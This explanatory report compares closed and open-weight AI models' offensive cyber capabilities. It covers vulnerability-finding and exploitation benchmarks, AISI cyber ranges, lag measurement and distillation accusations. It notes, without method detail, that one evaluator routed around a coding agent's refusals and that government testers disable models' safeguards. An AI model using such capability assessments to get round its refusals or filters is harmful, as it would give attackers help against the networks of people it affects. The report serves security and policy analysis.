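These repeats don't quite solve the search problem, because the author already knew which file to scan again. Someone looking for unknown flaws has to repeat the entire scan, which repeats the false alarms too. Suppose the invented detector runs three times and its errors are independent. Keeping every function flagged at least once catches nearly all 10 flaws but raises the false alarms to about 1,425. Keeping only functions flagged at least twice catches 97% of flaws and cuts the false alarms to about 72. Real errors are not always independent. In Fort's test, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the repaired function every time, so voting across their runs would not remove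 the mistake.

A different kind of check worked better. clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the flagged code. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. When the author fed in the FreeBSD finding separately, the filter kept it in all five runs. The exercise cost about $12. The author, who teaches a course on such systems, concludes that the results come from the scaffolding, and the evidence for this is good in the case of this flaw.

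Some models are too weak for this test. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos describes running a flaw-finding workflow on the faulty code he added to OpenBSD in 1998. A small distilled version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow, so he used GLM 5.1, a much larger open-weight model, on Z.ai's own hardware.

### Flaws the models could have read about

A model may also identify a famous flaw because its training data included an article about it. This risk was small in the first tests, since models such as Kimi K2 came out long before Anthropic's announcement. It grows with every new model, and the two showcase flaws are now nearly useless for testing the latest ones. Testing a model on a repaired version of the code is a partial check, because a model that has only learned that the function is faulty will probably flag the repaired version too.

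*Will It Mythos?*, by the developer swelljoe (2026), reduces the problem by testing models on nine flaws that Mythos had found and that probably became public after every tested model's training data ended. Each model received the name of the faulty file and could read the rest of the project, but got no hint about what to look for. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model MiMo and a version of Gemma 4, found four of the nine, though Gemma got extra attempts because its software kept crashing. Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified all nine when pointed straight at them, so the difficulty was in finding them.

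With one run per flaw, a score of four out of nine is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 73%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The models also had network access and could have looked the flaws up, although swelljoe saw no sign that they did. GPT-5.5 Pro found two flaws in four cases before using up its $100 budget. Google's coding agent refused eight of the nine requests, so swelljoe switched to another way of running the model. Otherwise, the refusals would have counted as failures of ability.

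The benchmark also favours Mythos, which scores nine out of nine because swelljoe picked the flaws from its successes. Mythos might score poorly on nine flaws that MiMo had found first. Still, the result shows that no available model, given one try, found all nine of Mythos's flaws, even with the right file open.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker must usually turn a flaw into an exploit, a working means of using it, and that is often harder than finding the flaw. Vidoc Security didn't attempt this. Fort asked models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned fluently, but none suggested the method Mythos had used to get round the main obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody ran them.

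The internet company Cloudflare compared models in the same harness. It reports, in a passage quoted by ndurner, that other frontier models would identify an interesting bug and explain well why it mattered, but stop before completing the attack. Anthropic describes a similar pattern on ExploitBench, where every model could trigger the flaws it was given but few got much further.

Exploitation is a useful test because success is easy to verify. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) used ten simulated targets on the research site dualuse.dev and gave a perfect score only when a model found and exploited the flaw by itself. DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1 overall but succeeded on different targets. Their combined score, taking the better result for each target, matched that of Claude Opus 4.7.

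The pair used twice as many tokens as Opus, but Lebovic reasonably replies that money is usually the limit. A full run cost $3.57 with DeepSeek v4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus. Picking the best result afterwards is fair here because an attacker knows at once which attempt worked. It would be cheating in a test of flaw-finding, where an attacker with two lists of warnings must still check both. Lebovic's comparison suggests that tests of one open-weight model at a time understate what a patient attacker could do with several. It doesn't show whether the pair could match Mythos, which Lebovic didn't test.

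### How big the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two abilities. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes this to several tests that used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and to others on which both models scored close to the maximum.

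Epoch AI found no good benchmark for discovering software flaws that the best models hadn't already nearly maxed out. Records of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the rise, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

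The reproduction tests fit this split fairly well, since available models found many of the showcased flaws once a harness had narrowed the search. The penetration tester's essay gives Mythos more credit for discovery. It cites the security company XBOW, which found Mythos "substantially better than prior models" at finding candidates in source code, and argues that curl is a poor guide because it gives attackers so little to attack. Mozilla credited Mythos with most of its security fixes in April.

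Semgrep was later able to test Mythos itself, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The test used 144 confirmed flaws of a single type, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and 80.0% of its reports were correct. The open-weight GLM 5.2 did slightly better, finding 16.0% of the flaws, with 82.6% of its reports correct. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws.

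This is weaker evidence against Mythos than it looks. Mythos ran only in Anthropic's harness, which searches for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to judge its answers. The choice of harness can greatly affect results. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three harnesses as in the worst. The type of flaw matters too. GLM 5.3 did worse than GLM 5.2 in this test, although Z.ai had reported that GLM 5.3 was much better at exploiting software.

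Those gains show up in a direct comparison that Anthropic's red team, its in-house attack testers, published in September. According to the results Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials on 100 randomly chosen exploitation tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Both success rates are low, but GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had come close to Mythos Preview on the ability that most clearly set Mythos Preview apart in the spring.

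## How to measure the months between closed and open models

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's own test GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting software. This puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at about four months only if coming close counts as catching up, exploitation represents other skills, and the lag is measured to the launch of GLM-5.3 rather than to the later release of its weights. Every figure for the lag depends on choices like these, and estimates for 2026 run from about four months to ten.

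### Time behind and capability behind

On a graph with release dates along the bottom and test scores up the side, the best closed models trace a line that climbs in steps. The best open-weight models trace another line, usually below it. The **lag** is the horizontal distance between the two. To calculate it for an open-weight model, take its score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the releases:

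`lag = release date of the open-weight model - release date of the first closed model to reach its score`

A small difference in score can change the measured lag a lot. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with open weights on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Of these two models, only Gemini 3 Pro reached K2.6's score, so the lag is 153 days, or five months. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have tied with GPT-5, and the lag would have been 256 days. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the uncertainty is much larger than 1.6 points.

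The vertical distance between the lines is the difference in capability on a given day. The speed of progress connects the two distances:

`difference in capability = lag × speed of progress`

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months and the average difference in capability at 8 points, or two points for each month of lag. If closed models began to improve twice as fast and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the difference would grow to 16 points. Anyone tracking only the lag would miss this increase.

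The rate of two points a month keeps this example simple, but it isn't a good estimate of real progress. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. The four-month figure is shorter partly because Epoch AI counts some models as having caught up when they are still slightly behind.

Progress in cyberattack skills has sped up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on tests by the firm Lyptus Research, which measured the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models lag by six months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long at the slower pace (2^(6/9.8)) and about 2.1 times as long at the faster pace (2^(6/5.7)).

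The calculation also gives only the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched. Defenders usually want to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until an open-weight model catches up. An average of past catch-up times therefore leaves out every ability that open models have yet to reach, and some of those may take the longest.

### General ability

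Epoch AI first estimated the average lag in October 2025, using models released since January 2023. It found a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and reported this in the headline as "around 3 months". The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

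The May 2026 analysis covered the first five months of that year. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The gap averaged four months by this test, and six months when the open-weight model's actual estimate had to be higher.

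The choice of rule therefore made a two-month difference, more than the whole change since October. Four months is also well within October's confidence interval, and the two analyses averaged differently, one across score levels and the other across days. The change since October is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, or on close imitations, while the owner of a private benchmark keeps its questions secret. Among models released up to the spring of 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

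Those figures are based on score thresholds, usually set every five percentage points on each benchmark. The lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

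The private figure may be somewhat too long. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores unnoticed. OpenAI had access to part of one private test, FrontierMath, and this could have helped closed models reach high scores sooner. All three reasoning benchmarks in the set were private, so part of the difference might come from a real weakness in open models' reasoning. The private figure is probably still the better guide for someone who wants a model for work that no benchmark covers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a long gap, about seven months, on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

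### Attack skills up to the summer of 2026

A model's score on a general index is weak evidence of whether it can break into a network, so government institutes test that directly. In July 2026 AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years of it, 19 were harder, and 8 required ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude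 Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Both open models matched the same closed models when AISI checked the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because the next step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a frontier model even when it was new.

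AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months combines these two results for GLM-5.2, so it is not a margin of error. V4-Pro's lag on the range must have been longer than seven months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag probably shrank. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before the large jumps of April 2026, and AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

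The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models in cyber capability and six months behind overall. In its full assessment, CAISI still judged the model "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

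The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot had published its weights. CAISI (2026) released the results on 23 July. One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The score depends on how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder suggests that distillation may partly explain the gap, since Anthropic's filters block the outputs that would teach these skills.

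On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. No model had done that before the spring. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's figures for the first two models to finish, which were 3 out of 10 runs for Mythos Preview and 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5.

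Kimi K3's lag in these results depends heavily on the measure. Moonshot launched it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was just over three months behind when measured by the date of a first complete run. Its lag on the final stage of ExploitBench can't be calculated, because it hadn't caught up. One success in ten is weak evidence, since it fits any true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average step is a better measure of typical performance, and Kimi K3 was clearly behind on it.

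### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3. This is more believable because the 24.4 it reported for GLM-5.2 agrees with the 24% that the institutes measured. If the set-ups were comparable, GLM-5.3 narrowed the difference between the best open-weight model and the American average from 44 points in July to about 22 in August.

GLM-5.3 is harder to compare with Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. The American average covers several models, which the institutes did not name, so it could be well below or above Mythos 5's score. Z.ai's comparisons with Fable 5 don't settle the question either, because of Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model.

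Axios headlined its 2026 article on GLM-5.3 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Two months later, Epoch AI placed the model 6 to 7 months behind closed models on an index of cyber benchmarks. Since GLM-5.3 launched in August, that gap puts it level with the closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview.

Both descriptions can be fair. A model can be close to the leader on exploitation but further behind across a wider set of skills, and Semgrep's test had already shown GLM-5.3 doing worse than GLM-5.2 at finding one type of flaw. "Nearly as good" also describes a difference in capability, not time. The same small difference can represent many months when the best closed models are improving slowly, but much less time when they are improving quickly.

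### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

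| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Starts inside the network. Antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled | Finished 3 of 10 runs, step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10 runs, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack. Patched machines, accounts with few privileges | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none, best run reached step 21 |
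| Zero Energy | No planted way in, and no known one | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

Both models used the same harness, without internet access. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Even if Moonshot's cut to the hacking data had some effect, Kimi could still carry out these attacks about as well as Mythos 5.

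The results support no stronger word than "comparably". With 3 successes against 2 in ten runs each, the true success rates could differ by more than a factor of two in either direction. AISI did not test exploit writing, Kimi K3's clearest weakness in July, so the match with Mythos 5 may not extend to it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had not reached the frontier of its own time either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every run they completed. Kovacs (2026) reported this breakthrough in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* a few days before the Kimi results. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" while the capability anyone can download has risen. Meanwhile, the best closed models have gone from finishing The Last Ones in a few runs out of ten to breaking into a network with no known weakness, which no open-weight model has yet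 done.

The length of the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on which release dates are compared.

| From | To | Days | What the count tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Mythos 5 to vetted partners, 9 June | Launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service, 23 October | 136 | When customers could use a comparable model without vetting by Anthropic |
| Release of Mythos 5 to vetted partners, 9 June | Publication of the weights, 4 November | 148 | When people could run and alter a comparable model outside its developer's control |
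| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Publication of the weights, 4 November | 211 | How much public warning defenders had |

Faisal gives the first count, about four and a half months. It suits a question about access, but Moonshot still controlled the model at that point. The second count, which is twelve days longer, is the right one for asking when a capability has escaped all control, because Moonshot could have changed its mind until then.

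A defender who took the April announcement seriously had 211 days, almost seven months, to prepare before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on these ranges. Some of the danger came sooner, as Kimi K3's complete run in July and GLM-5.3's exploitation results show.

The longest count may be the correct lag. By definition, the lag starts with the *first* closed model to reach a level, but AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the second model in its family. Epoch AI's review of Mythos describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, open-weight models took 211 days to reach that level, rather than 148. All three counts fall between four and seven months, which is consistent with AISI's July estimate.

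### Which way the errors point

Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. Testers may fail to get the best out of an open-weight model, for instance by using an unsuitable harness. AISI did not specially optimise its July set-up for open-weight models and says it therefore probably underestimated them slightly. Semgrep's comparison of harnesses suggests the effect could sometimes be larger, and an attacker with a downloaded model has plenty of time to find a good harness. An attacker can also retrain the model for the task, which the institutes did not attempt.

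Training towards benchmarks, by contrast, makes open-weight models seem to catch up sooner than they do, because it raises their scores more than their real ability. This should distort results less on AISI's new ranges than on a public test such as ExploitBench, because developers could not train their models on the ranges before release.

A further error comes from models that laboratories have not released. Epoch AI can include a model in its index only if enough public benchmark results exist, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best model for safety or business reasons. When they do, the true frontier is higher than the measured one and the lag is longer. Companies also have a model for a while before they announce it. If Lambert is right that American companies hold finished models much longer than Z.ai does, counting from release to release understates the lag between when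 each developer had the capability by several months. This matters a great deal for judging how far ahead the companies are, but less for a defender who wants to know when outsiders will get access.

It is harder to tell whether the lack of defenders on AISI's ranges makes the measured lag too long or too short. No human or automated defence fights back, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-run network. This distorts the lag only if some models are better than others at staying unnoticed. Closed models may well be better at this, in which case the real lag is longer, but the difference cannot be measured on a range without defenders.

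Even an accurate measure of the capability gap doesn't show how much help each model gives an ordinary user. AISI and CAISI switch off the safeguards on closed models to find the most that a model can do, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. A downloaded open-weight model refuses very little, while a stronger closed model refuses or redirects the same request from someone who has no vetted access and can't get past the filters. That person may get more help with an attack from the open-weight model on the day it comes out, even though it is months behind in every test.

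## How to trace the routes by which capability spreads

A closed model stays ahead for roughly four to seven months, but defenders can't tell from that lag how its rivals catch up. Rivals can read published research, make the same discovery themselves, train on the leader's outputs (distillation), get the leader's weights through a leak or theft, or download weights that another developer gives away. Anyone who wants to slow the spread has to know which route is in use. Hiding a model's reasoning, for example, makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent theft of the weights.

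### Published research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Its paper described the architecture and the source of the training text, web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, rebuilt the dataset from that description, adapted public code and trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published their weights in August, six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

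A paper helps less when the original model is expensive to build. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a report on the training method but without the data or training code. Researchers at Berkeley soon reproduced the basic effect for about $30, using reinforcement learning on a simple number puzzle to get a model to check its own work. A group at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, set out to rebuild the missing parts, and by May it had published 350,000 worked solutions generated by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model about as good as a small one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Neither group rebuilt R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters.

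Competitors can also learn from knowing that something works, because they can then judge which experiments are worth funding. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some using several times less training computation.

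Developers can slow this route by publishing less, as the closed laboratories already do. OpenMythos shows that a guess at the design is worth little on its own. But researchers talk and change jobs, so the larger obstacle is probably the experimentation needed to find out what works. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

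### Two laboratories, similar discoveries

Companies with similar models may develop the same capability without copying each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

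The companies published their proofs on the same day but may have found them at different times. OpenAI either already had a proof or produced one very quickly after learning that Anthropic had succeeded. It probably already had one, since its release included a version for the proof checker Lean. If so, Anthropic would have gained little by keeping its own proof secret.

The cryptography case is harder to interpret because it is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory with an equally strong model would probably find them too. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find, but each could stay secret for longer. Both companies brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they don't expect secrecy to protect them for years.

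Together the cases suggest that a well-funded laboratory should expect its closest rival to reach a similar result within months, and sometimes within days. This generalisation is weak because it rests on two coincidences, and other results came from one laboratory alone. Only OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem, in October, and only Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography on 30 November.

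Neither case is evidence of what others can do, because both companies have far more computing power than most developers, and the cryptography findings came from models that outsiders couldn't use. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but this doesn't show that it could find a new weakness in encryption. The announcement may help others a little by revealing that such weaknesses exist, but without the algorithms' names they don't know which ones to examine.

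### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it produces, so a rival has to train on that text. For each token in the teacher's answer, the student's error is

`error = -log(probability the student gave to that token)`

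The error is 4.6 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave 50%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, as in pretraining, except that the text is a stronger model's answers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says developers also use strong models to clean training data and to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the second case, the student model learns from its own attempts, and the teacher model only scores them.

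How much the student learns depends on its size and on the task. Epoch AI compiled the figures below for models that DeepSeek made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from R1. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
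| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, it has learned very little. Factual knowledge also transfers poorly to small models, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tests that require it.

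*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on written reasoning from three commercial models raised its score on school-level word problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and bare answers raised it only to 3%. On the harder MATH problems, its score reached between 12% and 16% with the reasoning and 11% with bare answers. Part of the first jump may come from learning to answer in the expected form, since a starting score below 1% is suspiciously low. The model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, so companies make distillation less useful when they hide the full text.

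Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled text mainly gives a model enough initial skill to succeed now and then, and that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Beren points out that DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 with no distilled reasoning, which was less efficient and "slightly wonky" but worked.

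Experiments conflict on whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better on its own. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than distillation did in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's own test, however, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation from R1 and 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone. The strength of the teacher probably explains much of this difference. A student can gain a lot from a much stronger teacher, but it gains less as it catches up.

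### The accusations and their evidence

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, mostly about reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data that matched the profiles of company staff, and reports from other firms. None of the three developers had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

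This is good evidence that somebody collected the data, although only Anthropic can check the logs. It doesn't show how much the data helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but he may be dismissing it too quickly. Under his assumption, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. However, DeepSeek's exchanges may have been shorter than Lambert's average.

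The evidence that GLM-5.2 was distilled from other models was much weaker when people first made the claim. Anthropic's February post had not named Z.ai, the model's developer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested the model "may be" a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios gives no evidence for the suggestion, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats distillation from Claude as a fact.

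In September, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that three American agencies had named Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun in an advisory. Anthropic separately attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Z.ai over 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, they began on 15 June at the earliest. That was too late for the exchanges to be used to train GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in the middle of June, but they could have been used to train GLM-5.3.

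Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, made the accusation about Kimi K3 six days after the model's launch. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) quotes him as having "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable. CyberScoop points out that he didn't explain how the government knew. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) wrote *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*.

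Moonshot had little time to train K3 on answers from Fable 5, because it launched K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic also had to disable Fable 5 for part of that time after an American export order of 12 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in late post-training, but hardly in the first training run. It may have relied more on other Claude models. Anthropic puts Moonshot's exchanges with all Claude models at over 23 million from May to July, according to EconoTimes. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

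Responding on the companies' behalf, China's Ministry of Commerce denied the distillation of American models but called distillation a common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second point is fair, since Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models (Sokhansanj, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026). The denial is harder to accept, because Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

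### Do Kimi K3's weak spots point to distillation?

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by much more on ExploitBench than on many general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters explain the difference. They block advanced requests about attacks, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain many programming examples but very few of exploitation. The government testers switched such filters off, so they measured an ability that a distiller could hardly have reached.

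The explanation is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. CNAS makes the general objection that a company short of computing power might concentrate on the skills that earn money, which would produce the same pattern in its model. GLM-5.2 also fits the explanation badly, because CAISI (2026) put it closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall, while a model distilled through filters should lag more in cyber skills than overall.

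An older argument, from an April White House memorandum, is that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer consistently holds and cites the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1. If a student model can keep learning by itself, its weaknesses are poor evidence of where its early training data came from.

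### How many months distillation saves

In 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said he had seen no good estimate of how much distillation shortens the four-month lag reported by Epoch AI. The analyses published since then don't provide one. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that no outsider has. Anthropic has argued that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

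The closest thing to an estimate measures computing power rather than time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

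A saving in computation can be turned into time with an assumption about how fast the leaders advance:

`months saved = 12 × log(saving) / log(yearly growth)`

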